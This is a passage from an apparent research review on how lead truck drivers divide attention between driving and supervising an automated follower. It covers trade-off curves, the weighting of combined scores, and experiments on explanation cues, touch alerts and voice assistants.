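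Reliable cues helped people with lower spatial ability most. *Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks* (2008), the journal article on that experiment, reports that with cues for the gun, they did as well with the robot as people with higher spatial ability. When the cues gave false alarms, students with lower spatial ability found 57% of enemy targets in the gunnery task, compared with 75% for those with higher ability. The two groups found almost the same share when the cues missed targets. Chen suggests that false alarms require more searching, which people with high spatial ability do better.

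People with lower spatial ability also tended to prefer the on-screen icon, while those with higher ability preferred the vibrating belt. The icon takes some of the visual attention that the search needs. If drivers can choose how a follower alerts them, some of those who find it hardest to watch two things at once could pick the alert that gives them more to look at.

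## Why the combined score and the subtask scores can disagree

When the robot in Chen and Terrence's study was semi-autonomous, students whose cues gave false alarms found slightly more enemy targets at the gunnery station, while students whose cues missed targets found more targets with the robot. An army could add the two scores to choose between the cueing systems, but the total can rise while performance on one task gets worse, and it can show a clear improvement when neither score does on its own.

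### The trade-off curve

Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow described the trade-off curve in 1975 and called it the performance operating characteristic. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, developed the idea with tools from economics. They compare a person doing two tasks to a farmer who divides land, labour and water between corn and rice. Once all of these resources are in use, the farmer can grow more corn only by growing less rice.

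For a lead driver, the curve shows the best supervision score the driver can reach at each level of driving. Scores on or below the curve are possible, and scores above it are out of reach. Suppose a driver is told what to put first on different runs and gets these (invented) scores out of 100:

| What the driver puts first | Driving | Supervision | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving | 94 | 45 | 139 |
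| Both equally | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Supervision | 84 | 72 | 156 |
| Supervision, almost ignoring the road | 70 | 78 | 148 |

The slope of the curve shows how much supervision the driver gains for each point of driving given up. The gain is almost 4 points between the first two rows and less than half a point between the last two.

Navon and Gopher expect most curves to bend this way, because two tasks rarely need the same mix of resources. In their example, picking eggplants takes five labourers per tractor, while harvesting potatoes takes one. A farmer who gives up potatoes frees too many tractors and too few labourers for eggplants, so each further shift from potatoes to eggplants adds fewer eggplants. If two tasks shared no resources, the curve would have a square corner, and the person could do both as well as either alone.

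### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

Now suppose the same driver tries two explanation displays, with the instruction to treat both tasks equally:

| Display | Driving | Supervision | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Display A | 84 | 72 | 156 |
| Display B | 90 | 66 | 156 |

The totals for displays A and B are equal, but only B improved on what the driver could do without an explanation. When told to put supervision first, the driver had already matched display A's scores of 84 and 72 without any explanation. Display A moved attention from the road to the follower, which an instruction alone could have done. With display B, supervision improved and driving did not get worse, so the curve moved outward, at least at that point.

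An experimenter who tested the driver only under the "equal" instruction could not know that 84 and 72 lie on the old curve. Sperling and Dosher (1986), in *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing*, warn that comparing two conditions at single points can get even the direction of the difference wrong, because people may divide their attention differently in each. They make the same objection to the common shortcut of having people protect a main task and using their losses on a second task to measure how much attention the main one needs. Two main tasks with quite different demands can produce the same loss at one end of their curves.

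To trace a curve, the experimenter has to change people's priorities through instructions or payoffs. Navon and Gopher consider this the only valid method. Making the road harder to drive doesn't work, because it changes the curve instead of moving the driver along it.

Sperling and Dosher describe an experiment by Sperling and M. J. Melchner in which people watched arrays of characters flash past at four a second. One array held two numerals among the letters, a large one near the edge and a small one in the centre, and people had to report both. The instructions were to give 90% of their attention to the centre, 90% to the edge, or equal attention to both. As people found more numerals in one place, they found fewer in the other, by almost the same amount.

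Sperling and Melchner also measured each search alone, and they got different curves when they changed the central task. With equal attention, people kept 66% of their single-task performance in the original pairing. They kept 82% when the central numeral was as large as the outer one but partly obscured, and 54% when they had to look for a letter among numerals in the centre. The 54% is barely above the 50% they could have reached by always doing one search and ignoring the other. The participants did not steer a vehicle or judge an agent, so the method applies to lead drivers better than the percentages do.

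A full comparison of one explanation display with no explanation would need nine conditions: both tasks together under three priority instructions, with and without the display; supervising alone, with and without the display; and driving alone. A smaller design would trace the trade-off curve without explanations, then check whether scores with the display under one priority instruction lie above it. This can show that the display does more than shift attention between the tasks under that instruction, but not whether it would also help drivers with other priorities.

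A driver can improve on both tasks without the curve having moved. The curve describes performance at full capacity, and a bored or unpractised driver scores below it. A new display might raise both scores just by making a bored driver more alert. Practice before the measured runs and pay for good performance make this less likely, and a workload rating can help detect it.

### How the weights pick the winner

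Most experiments have no curve, only a pair of scores for each condition. The army experiment's semi-autonomous condition shows how much then depends on the weights. The table gives weighted averages of the share of enemy targets found at the gunnery station (alone in the 100% row) and the share of the robot's targets found (alone in the 0% row):

| Weight on gunnery | Cues with false alarms | Cues with misses |
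|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| 50% | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| 70% | 57.7 | 59.6 |
| 85% | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 95% | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| 100% | 55.1 | 53.3 |

Miss-prone cues are 10.3 points ahead on the robot task and 1.8 points behind on gunnery. If w is the weight on gunnery, the two systems tie when:

1.8 × w = 10.3 × (1 − w), so w = 10.3 ÷ 12.1 = 85%

Miss-prone cues therefore give the higher combined score unless gunnery carries more than about 85% of the weight. A commander who cares mostly about threats to the crew's own vehicle could reasonably set gunnery's weight above or below that.

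This calculation uses group averages, and Chen and Terrence did not test any weighted sum. With 12 students in each group and the published standard deviations, the robot difference is about 1.5 times its standard error and the gunnery difference is about a sixth of its standard error, so neither would normally count as significant. Students with miss-prone cues found about 64 of the 120 enemy targets on average, and the other group found about 66. If the students with miss-prone cues had found three more on average, they would have been ahead under every weight.

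With the other two robot tasks, false-alarm-prone cues led on both the gunnery and robot scores, so they also lead on the combined score however the two are weighted. But this gunnery score leaves out neutral targets, which gives them zero weight. If neutral targets count as much as enemy ones, miss-prone cues have the higher gunnery score during monitoring. The robot scores during monitoring were almost identical, so miss-prone cues would then have the higher combined score unless the robot task carried nearly all the weight.

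A plain total gives more weight to subtasks that offer more chances to score. In the four-display experiment by Kulomäki and colleagues, a well-timed reset earned 10 points on any display, and a counter showed the running total. Because the busiest display needed resetting about four times as often as the quietest, it supplied 49% of the available rewards and the quietest 11%. Kulomäki and colleagues intended this difference, to give the displays different priorities. A driving study could easily create one by accident if it gave one point for each lane correction and one for each agent error caught, since drivers correct their steering far more often than a decent agent makes mistakes.

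### A gain in the total that neither task shows

Suppose an explanation improves both driving and supervision by 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between people's scores. An ordinary experiment would probably miss gains that small in either score alone. They may show up in the combined score, because shifting attention between the tasks tends to raise one score and lower the other. Drivers who favour the road do better at driving and worse at supervision, and adding the scores removes much of that difference.

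If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and r is the correlation between them:

Standard deviation of the total = √(1 + 1 + 2r)

With a correlation of −0.6, the standard deviation of the total is √0.8, or about 0.89. The two gains add up to 0.4, or about 0.45 standard deviations of the total (0.4 ÷ 0.89). The last column of the table shows roughly how many people each of two separate groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

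| What the study tests | Gain in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| One task alone | 0.20 | 390 |
| Total, correlation −0.6 | 0.45 | 80 |
| Total, correlation 0 | 0.28 | 200 |
| Total, correlation +0.6 | 0.22 | 310 |

A study with 80 people per group could therefore report a significant gain in the total and no significant gain in either subtask score, even with a correct analysis. That result would not show that performance improved on both tasks, because a gain of 0.5 in supervision and a loss of 0.1 in driving would produce the same total.

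The correlation can also be positive. Able people often do well at both tasks, as students with high spatial ability did in the army's earlier experiments, and this raises the correlation. If the same people use both displays, the relevant correlation is between the changes in their two scores from one display to the other, because stable differences in ability cancel out.

A negative correlation between the two scores would not have made the army comparison conclusive. With equal weights, miss-prone cues are 4.3 points ahead, which is about 0.65 standard errors if the scores are uncorrelated and only about 1 if the correlation is −0.6.

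If an explanation lowers driving by 0.3 standard deviations and raises supervision by 0.3, the total does not change, no matter how many people take part. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanation did nothing, even though it had shifted attention from driving to supervision. Subtracting the driving score from the supervision score reveals this shift as a difference of 0.6. But a correlation of −0.6 between the two scores, which makes the total more precise, also makes the difference more variable. The difference has a standard deviation of 1.79, so the shift amounts to 0.34 standard deviations, which is hardly easier to detect than the change in one task.

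### Unequal scales and ceilings

Two percentages may not be comparable if drivers vary much more on one than on the other. Suppose most drivers keep the truck properly in its lane for 92% to 98% of a run, while the share of agent errors they catch ranges from 20% to 80%. If a display lowers a typical driver's lane keeping from 96% to 92% and raises errors caught from 50% to 58%, the sum of the two percentages rises by 4 points, although that driver now steers like one of the worst.

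Dividing each change by the standard deviation across drivers gives a different answer. If the standard deviation is 2 points for driving and 16 for supervision, driving falls by 2 standard deviations and supervision rises by half of one, so the total falls. This conversion is common, but it makes the weights depend on who took part. A more varied group of drivers would have a larger standard deviation, so the same loss of lane keeping would count for less. In the army example, the conversion raises the gunnery weight that produces a tie from 85% to about 90%.

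A score that stays at its maximum can hide a change in performance. A truck 2.5 metres wide has half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so a driver who strays up to 20 centimetres from the centre is in lane 100% of the time, and so is one who strays up to 40. If a display makes a driver stray up to 40 centimetres instead of 20, the driving score stays at 100%, and any gain in supervision seems to come without any loss in driving.

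Performance can also stop improving well below a perfect score. Norman and Bobrow called a task resource-limited while more attention improves performance, and data-limited once it doesn't. For example, looking longer at a blurred camera view won't make the lane markings visible. The course handout *Resource Allocation Theory* quotes their view that most processes have both resource-limited and data-limited regions.

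On the trade-off curve, a data-limited stretch is flat because giving up more driving performance no longer improves supervision. Navon and Gopher caution that a flat stretch can also occur when the person has freed the wrong resource. For example, ignoring the follower's spoken reports doesn't improve a driver's lane keeping if steering needs more time with eyes on the road. The remedy depends on the cause, since a blurred picture calls for a better camera, while too little looking time calls for a display that takes less time to read.

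### Adding, multiplying or taking the worse score

People who agree on scales and weights can still combine two scores in different ways. Sperling and Dosher use the example of a student whose two classes overlap. Class A runs from noon to 3 p.m. and class B from 2 to 4 p.m. The student can switch rooms once, and the exam score in each class equals the share of that class the student attends.

| Student leaves A at | Score in A | Score in B | Average | A counts 3, B counts 2 | Product | Worse score |
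|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2:00 | 67% | 100% | 83% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 2:24 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 3:00 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Leaving at 2:00 gives the best result whether the two class scores are averaged or multiplied. With weights of 3 and 2, any time between 2:00 and 3:00 is equally good. If the student has to score 80% in both classes, they must leave at 2:24. All of these choices lie on the same trade-off curve, so the best time depends on the scoring rule while the student's ability stays the same.

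In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one task can always make up for a low score on the other. Navon and Gopher give piano playing as a case where this isn't true, because playing better with the right hand doesn't make up for wrong notes in the left. They think most pairs of tasks fall in between, so that as performance on one task gets worse, each further drop takes a larger gain on the other to offset.

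They also point out that, with fixed weights and a straight-line trade-off curve, the best total is nearly always at one end of the curve, where the person does as little as possible of one task. A driver who maximised such a score would stop supervising or stop attending to the road. For a lead driver, a minimum driving standard makes more sense than any of these formulas. The study would set the standard first, then compare supervision scores only among displays that meet it.

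### Rare failures

Averages treat a disaster as one bad result among many. Imagine 200 runs without explanations and 200 with them, each containing one error by the follower:

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follower's errors caught | 160 (80%) | 168 (84%) |
| Runs without a collision | 199 (99.5%) | 197 (98.5%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 89.8% | 91.3% |
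| Cost at $500 a missed error and $50,000 a collision | $70,000 | $166,000 |

The average improves while the cost more than doubles. The prices are invented, but any realistic ones would differ by a large factor.

Weighting by severity makes the result depend on three collisions versus one, a difference that chance could easily produce. No experiment of ordinary size can settle whether the difference is real, because even if a display led to no collisions in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Hard braking and short gaps to the vehicle ahead are more frequent, so they are more useful measures, provided they predict collisions.

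### When people know the scoring rule

If participants know the scoring rule, it affects what they do as well as the analysis. In the typing and tracking experiments, for example, people adjusted their visits according to how they were paid.

Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, used a scoring rule to make people choose between two tasks. Thirty drivers in a simulator supervised a car that steered and kept its speed by itself but could not go round a stopped vehicle. They also had to find and touch a letter Q among letter Os on a screen to their right. Their situation differed considerably from that of a lead truck's driver, because they were supervising the car they sat in and their manual task was a series of taps.

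Drivers earned 1 point for each completed search. They lost 15 points for coming within 250 feet (76 metres) of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop by the car. The highest scorers won cash. Petersen and colleagues wanted this scoring rule to make drivers consider how much to rely on the car so that they could concentrate on the search.

Each driver did three sessions of about ten minutes. The car gave no messages in one session and announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" in another. In the third, it followed that announcement with either "Take control now" or "No action needed".

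| Messages | Time looking at the road | Distance from the stopped vehicle at lane change |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18% | 97 m |
| Announcement | 12% | 130 m |
| Announcement and advice | 12.5% | 85 m |

Drivers looked at the road about a third less when they got messages, but Petersen and colleagues found no reliable overall effect on the number of searches completed. In the sessions with advice, drivers who trusted the car more completed more searches. Drivers also stayed in their lane longer with advice than with the announcement alone. Petersen and colleagues interpret this longer stay as trust, though it also brought the average driver to within 9 metres of a penalty. A single points total would have combined these results into one number.

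The size of the penalties probably mattered. Drivers completed about 145 searches in a session, or one every 4 seconds, so a 15-point penalty cancelled out the points from a minute of searching. Skipping a two-second look at the road gained about half a point, which was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of a 25-point penalty for a collision or emergency stop by less than 2 percentage points. Few people would take that risk in a real car. If the penalties had been ten times larger, the limit would have been 0.2 percentage points. Because only the top scorers won cash, a driver who was behind also had a reason to take risks.

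All three conditions used the same rule, so the rule can't by itself explain the differences between them. The study did not test how the rule affected behaviour, but the messages might have had a different effect if the penalties had been heavier. Some drivers might then have kept looking at the road regardless of the messages.

Participants who aren't given a rule for weighing the two tasks follow their own priorities. Sperling and Dosher consider these priorities hard to discover and likely to change, so they advise experimenters to make the payoffs as explicit as possible. Researchers should also give participants the same rule they use in the analysis. Otherwise, a driver who was told to put the road first will lose points in an equally weighted total for following that instruction.

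### What a study should report

A study of explanations should report a score for driving alone and, for each display, a score for supervision alone. If an explanation raises the supervision score from 60% to 70% both with and without driving, it makes the agent easier to judge but does not reduce the supervision points lost when people also drive.

Studies should report both subtask scores for every condition, with their standard deviations and the correlation between them. Readers can recalculate a weighted average from the two means, as with the army data, but they can't test it statistically without the correlation. Studies should also count collisions and other serious failures separately, and report the number of runs in which they could have happened.

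Researchers should set the weights before seeing any results and justify them with something outside the data, such as repair costs, accident costs or the judgement of people who do the job. If each display is ahead on one task, researchers with enough freedom to choose the weights afterwards could give either one the higher combined score. Any minimum standard for driving should have the same kind of justification.

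Finally, the report should give the results under other plausible weights, including the weight at which the verdict changes. For the army's semi-autonomous condition, it would include a table like the one above and the 85% threshold, with a measure of the threshold's uncertainty. An officer who thinks the crew's own safety deserves 90% of the weight could then see that the verdict changes and that it depends on two enemy targets out of 120.

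## What explanation cues offer and what they cost

An explanation can help a driver do both jobs or only shift attention between them, depending on what the driver learns from it and how much attention that takes. An **explanation cue** is a message from or about the agent that describes what the agent is doing, why, what it will do next or how sure it is. An **alert** signals that something needs attention now, without giving a reason. If the follower truck stops, a chime in the lead truck is an alert, while "Stopped, GPS signal lost" is an explanation cue.

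An alert always calls for attention, but an explanation cue can let the driver keep looking at the road. After hearing "Slowing for the bridge", a driver who notices the follower drop back may not need to look at it. If a car announces "Obstacle ahead" before it brakes, the message both explains the braking and warns of the obstacle. If people drive better with that message than in silence, either the explanation or the warning could be the reason. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experimenter has to compare the message with an alert that comes at the same moment and has no content.

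### What a cue can contain

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced a model of what operators need to know about an agent. A later summary by Chen, Barnes and colleagues lists three levels of transparency: the agent's current actions and plans (level 1), its reasoning (level 2), and its projection of future outcomes (level 3). Uncertainty is not a separate level in that summary, but it can apply to any of the three.

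| Content | Level | Example from a follower truck | Use to the lead driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action or plan | 1 | "Stopping" | Knowing what the follower is doing without looking |
| Reason | 2 | "GPS signal lost" | Judging whether the action makes sense |
| Prediction | 3 | "Should move again in 20 seconds" | Choosing when to look next |
| Uncertainty | Any | "Position may be off by a metre" | Deciding how far to rely on the rest |

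A prediction probably frees attention most directly, because it shows the driver when the next check is due. A reason frees attention only if the driver can work out a prediction from it. For example, "GPS signal lost" is enough for a driver who knows that the Missouri follower stops if the signal does not return within 45 seconds, but a new driver would still have to check the follower.

Information about uncertainty seems to help people mainly by showing them when not to rely on the agent. The National Academies describe an experiment in which adding reasons raised correct use of an agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by 14%.

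### When the driver gets it

A driver can learn about the follower before, during or after the shift. A briefing beforehand, such as "it often loses its signal at bridges", takes no attention away from driving. A cue during the shift does, but it can cover what is happening at that moment, which a briefing can't. If the driver has to request the cue, they can choose a quiet moment, but they need to realise there is something to ask, and asking takes attention too. An explanation after the shift comes too late to prevent that night's errors but may help with the next night's.

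The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the agent is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for its past actions. They expect people working under time pressure to depend mostly on the live display, because they generally can't absorb a long explanation when workload is high. Experts disagree about how much the live display should contain. Some think training will go out of date as agents learn, so operators need more information in real time. Others think busy operators can't use the extra information and should get it in briefings and debriefings.

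The reasons for a follower truck's behavior belong mostly in the briefing, as long as the truck keeps behaving as described. A software update could change that behavior and make an earlier briefing wrong.

The timing of an explanation also matters. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* describes an experiment with people riding in an autonomous car. The car explained its plan before acting, explained afterwards, acted without explaining, or asked permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action. Greater trust doesn't necessarily free attention, but an explanation given after a sudden manoeuvre comes too late to prevent the glance that the manoeuvre provokes.

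### The argument that explanations free attention

The case for explanation cues has three premises:

1. A cue helps the driver predict what the agent will do.
2. A driver who can predict the agent needs to check it less often.
3. The driver spends the time saved on driving.

An explanation cue can't help a driver predict what the agent will do if the agent doesn't detect its own problem. When the Missouri follower lost its signal and drifted over fresh paint, a message about the signal would have been true but would have left out the drift. Explanations can also make drivers more confident without improving their predictions. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations carried a risk of over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Experimenters can check for this by asking drivers to predict the agent's next action, with and without the cue, instead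 of asking whether they trust it.

Better prediction doesn't always reduce the need for checks. A cue such as "Weak signal for the next two kilometres" should make a driver look more often, which improves supervision but takes time from driving. A driver who knows the follower's planned move still has to check that it happens. Drivers may also keep checking out of habit, like the people in Perkins and colleagues' model who return to a capable robot as often as before. It is more plausible that better prediction improves the timing of checks. If a cue moves a check from an open stretch to a bridge, the driver can catch more errors without saving any time.

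The saved time may not improve the manual task. Drivers in Petersen and colleagues' study looked at the road less when the car gave messages, but did not reliably complete more searches. A lead driver might gain a few seconds on a straight, empty road, where another look at the lane adds little, and then receive the cue during a lane change. However, drivers give the road high priority, so they may be more likely to use spare time than people doing a search task.

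### The break-even point

All three premises can hold and the driver can still lose, because the cue itself takes time. The simplest calculation is:

Gain = checks saved × length of a check − time to process the cue

Suppose a text cue takes 4 seconds to read and understand, and saves the driver three checks of 1.5 seconds each. The driver gains half a second (3 × 1.5 − 4). If the cue saves only two checks, the driver loses a second. At three checks saved per cue, a cue at every lost signal, 6 to 14 times an hour in Missouri, would gain the driver only 3 to 7 seconds an hour.

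The half second gained from the cue may not make up for the longer look needed to read it. At 50 km/h, a truck travels about 56 metres during a 4-second look and 21 metres during a 1.5-second check. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, note that US guidelines for in-car displays limit a single glance to 2 seconds. The driver could read the cue in two glances, but if reorienting for the extra glance takes half a second, that would cancel the gain.

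A spoken cue lets the driver keep their eyes on the road, but listening still takes some attention. The conflict matrix therefore shows less conflict with driving for speech than for a display, but more than zero. If a second of listening distracts the driver as much as a quarter of a second of looking away, a 4-second spoken cue distracts as much as looking away for 1 second.

| Cue | Calculation | Gain |
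|---|---|---:|
| Text, three checks saved | 4.5 − 4 | 0.5 s |
| Text, two checks saved | 3 − 4 | −1.0 s |
| Speech, three checks saved | 4.5 − 1 | 3.5 s |
| Speech, three checks saved, one look to confirm | 4.5 − 1 − 1.5 | 2.0 s |

The figure of a quarter is a guess, and it would be higher for a message that requires the driver to picture the follower's position.

Skipping checks can also cause a driver to miss errors, which we have ignored so far. In the earlier example, the driver checks every 10 seconds and catches every error, because each can be corrected for 10 seconds after it begins. If a cue such as "path clear" leads the driver to skip three checks, the next check comes 40 seconds after the last. An error that begins at a random moment in those 40 seconds has a 25% chance of being caught in time, because it must begin in the last 10 seconds.

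Suppose also that an error found late takes 60 seconds more attention than one found in time. If the agent makes an error after a share p of its cues, the expected loss per cue is 0.75 × 60 × p, or 45p seconds. The text cue's half-second gain disappears once errors follow more than about 1 in 90 cues. For the spoken cue, the threshold is about 1 in 13. These thresholds cover only attention, and no saving in seconds would justify the cue if a late discovery meant that a truck had reached the work crew.

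The errors may also occur where the driver has stopped looking, as with the neutral targets that Chen's vibrating belt did not cover. The same problem arises when a follower reports "path clear" because its sensors have missed something.

Feng (2026) applies similar reasoning to dialogue in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a synthesis of earlier research on cars that may hand control to a person. A question from the car is worthwhile only if its benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. Feng points out that these demands are harder to estimate for a dialogue than for a fixed message, because an ambiguous answer can lead to another question while the car keeps moving.

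### "How" and "why" messages while driving

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre simulated course by hand for about half an hour. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the fourth heard no message.

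Of six driving measures, including collisions and speeding, only the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road differed reliably. Students who heard only the "how" message ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. The "why" message made no difference for students who did not hear the "how" message. The experiment therefore supports adding a reason to "Car is braking", but not the broader claim that giving a reason is better than saying nothing.

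The gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is about 3.7 times its standard error, assuming 16 students in each group, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall test of how the two messages combine gives weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.011, although Koo and colleagues report it as below 0.01. That result would not be significant at the usual threshold after a strict correction for testing six measures.

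Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, even for steering, and left them wondering why it was braking. Wondering would take attention from steering just when drivers needed it. The experiment measured neither effect.

They also conclude that drivers felt worst with the combined message and best with the reason alone. This is hard to reconcile with the published averages. The scale is supposed to run from 1 to 10, with higher scores for better feelings, yet the combined message scored 15.57 and the reason alone 11.75. The conclusion makes sense if the numbers are totals in which a higher score means worse feelings. The length of the combined message would also fit the conclusion. Its seven words take longer to say than the second or so between the voice and the braking, so students probably heard part of the explanation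 while the car was already slowing.

The result applies poorly to the driver of a lead truck, because Koo's students were driving the car that the message described and could use "Obstacle ahead" for their own steering. If a follower 700 feet back brakes for an obstacle, the lead driver may already have passed it, and the same message could make them search an empty road ahead.

### Specific reasons can expose mistakes

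In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied 39 passengers in a virtual-reality simulator who heard an autonomous car explain its actions but could not take control. Specific explanations gave details of what the car had detected, so passengers could notice when it had mistaken, say, a van for a bus. Abstract explanations were too vague to reveal any of these errors.

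Omeiza and colleagues found that passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed errors. But abstract explanations did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones that revealed very few errors. The study also found no significant link between passengers' anxiety and their eye movements.

Learning about a harmless mistake may help a supervisor a lot, though it does little for a passenger who can't intervene. If the follower's explanation is "stopping for a cyclist" but the camera shows a traffic cone, the driver learns that its object detection is unreliable and that "path clear" deserves less trust. A vaguer cue, "stopping for an obstacle", would have hidden the error. It might save the driver more checks, but the driver should have made some of them.

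Specific cues could still prompt drivers to check too often. Confusing a van with a bus rarely affects how a follower should drive, so a driver who checks after every wrong label would waste time. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because none of the passengers supervised an agent while driving another vehicle.

### Cues through touch

*Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) tested people who played Fruit Ninja, a touchscreen game, while riding in a simulated self-driving car. Some felt vibration patterns that stood for different road and traffic situations, and the rest got no cues.

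People who received the vibrations answered more questions about the road situation correctly and looked up from the game less often. Together, these results are good support for the first two premises of the argument, because complacency alone would have made people look up less without improving their answers.

But they did no better at the game, which matches Petersen and colleagues' result. The glances they avoided may have been too short to affect the score, or recognising the vibrations may have used up the attention they saved by looking less. In both studies, people rode in the car they were monitoring. A driver also has more to gain from extra time watching the road than a player has from extra time on a game, so these results weaken the third premise without refuting it.

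Vibrations also have practical limits. Drivers have to learn what each pattern means, and Pandey ran a first study to choose patterns that people could tell apart. A few patterns can signal a situation, but they can't easily explain an unfamiliar decision. In a real truck, the engine and the road surface add their own vibrations.

### Preparing for one task can slow another

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) compared an informative cue with a generic one that was effectively an alert. The 45 participants watched videos of a car driving itself on an empty four-lane road and waited to take over, until a symbol appeared for three-quarters of a second. The informative symbol showed whether they would have to change lane or change speed, while the generic one showed only that one of these tasks was coming. Participants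 then saw the exact lane or speed required and pressed a left or right button.

In half the trials, between the symbol and their response, participants also had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This task simulated an interruption such as a phone call.

People responded to the takeover task in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after a generic one. The difference was 50 milliseconds without an interruption and 37 with one. Error rates were below about 1% and did not differ reliably. Berger and colleagues conclude that cars should use informative cues and block distractions such as phone calls during a takeover.

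People were slower at the word task after an informative cue, taking 787 milliseconds to judge the letters compared with 756 after a generic one. This is probably because they had begun to prepare for a particular task and had to set it aside. In interrupted trials, the informative cue made the takeover 37 milliseconds faster and the word task 31 milliseconds slower, a net gain of 6 milliseconds.

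A lead driver could be interrupted by a braking car, and nobody can block that interruption. A cue that prepares the driver to help the follower might then delay the driver's response to the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than half a metre in 31 milliseconds, but planning a route round an obstacle is much harder than pressing one of two buttons and could cause a longer delay.

The advantage of informative cues also shrank with practice, having been largest at the start. The interruption reliably reduced that advantage only from about a fifth of the way through the experiment to the halfway point. Drivers who get a few cues a night may therefore behave differently from participants who got 240 in one session.

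### Talking to an assistant while driving

A driver could also ask the agent for an explanation and discuss the answer. Monk and colleagues measured how demanding such a conversation is for drivers. Participants drove on public roads in Maryland at up to 45 mph while talking to Gemini Live, Google's large language model voice assistant. The method section describes a balanced group of 24 drivers, but the abstract gives 32. Two of the five authors work for Google.

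A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger. No response within 2.5 seconds counted as a miss. The table compares the assistant with other tasks. Drivers did all of them while following a navigation display. The last column is calculated from the average lengths of glances at the screen and at the road.

| Task while driving | Signals missed | Time looking at the screen |
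|---|---:|---:|
| Navigation display only | 29% | 5% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% | 6% |
| One question to the assistant | 45% | 15% |
| Longer conversation with the assistant | 43% | 8% |
| Mental arithmetic while memorizing words | 52% | 2% |

Talking to the assistant was about as demanding as a phone call, and drivers missed about 50% more signals than with navigation alone. They did not miss more as a conversation went on. Asking a single question took the largest share of looking time, probably because drivers had to tap the screen twice to start the assistant and often again to stop it. The average glance was still well under 2 seconds.

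Monk and colleagues consider the assistant safe to use, partly because large studies of everyday driving have not linked hands-free calls to more crashes. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, leaving a larger gap or pausing the conversation. But this evidence is about driving, not supervising an agent. Pausing is harmless in a call with a friend, but it may leave the follower waiting in traffic for an answer it needs. A driver discussing one problem with the follower could also miss the alert for the next.

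A short spoken cue should demand less of the driver than these conversations, because speaking interferes with driving more than listening does. The conversation result applies better to explanations on request, where the driver has to phrase a question and may want to ask another.

The drivers hardly noticed the added demand on their attention. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median agreement that the task took a lot of mental effort was 1, both with the assistant and with navigation alone. Much of the reassurance about explanation cues rests on ratings like these. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) conclude from workload ratings that greater transparency need not mean more work for the operator. The National Academies found several studies that agree and one in which uncertainty information did raise workload. If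 drivers can miss 50% more signals and still rate a task as effortless, a low rating is weak evidence that a cue leaves their attention on the road.

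## Experiments on explanations for supervisors with a second task

Workload ratings can miss the demands a cue adds, so a better test is to give people a second task and score both tasks. In the experiment closest to the lead driver's situation, people played a video game by hand while they watched a small robot.

### Playing Snake while watching a robot

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play Snake on a laptop while a toy robot, Cozmo, crossed a map on the table beside them. In Snake, the player uses the arrow keys to steer a chain of squares towards food, and loses if the chain hits a wall or itself. Participants couldn't pause the game, so they risked losing whenever they looked at the robot.

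Each map was about a metre across and had 36 squares. Participants had to press a button when the robot entered a particular kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them heard only this instruction. The other half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid the comets, and that they should press the button if it hit one anyway.

Each participant did three runs of about a minute, first on a map of ancient Egypt, then on the map of space, then on a map of a city. The robot entered a forbidden square early in one run, late in another, and not at all in the remaining one, in an order that varied between participants. The experimenter used the same robot each time but changed the coloured tape on its back so that participants would think there were three robots.

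Rosenthal and Carter measured how people played in two 20-second windows per run, one around the time of the early error and one around the time of the late error, even in runs where the robot did not make that error. They counted key presses and lost games, and timed the gaps between key presses. They also timed how long people took to report an error.

Averaged over the three maps, the explanation made no reliable difference to any of these measures. On the first two maps, however, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than people without it. On the last map, the two groups pressed about the same number of keys, and the gap in lost games was smaller. This change in the explanation's effect was statistically significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). Only the result for lost games would remain significant after a strict correction for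 testing three game measures, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

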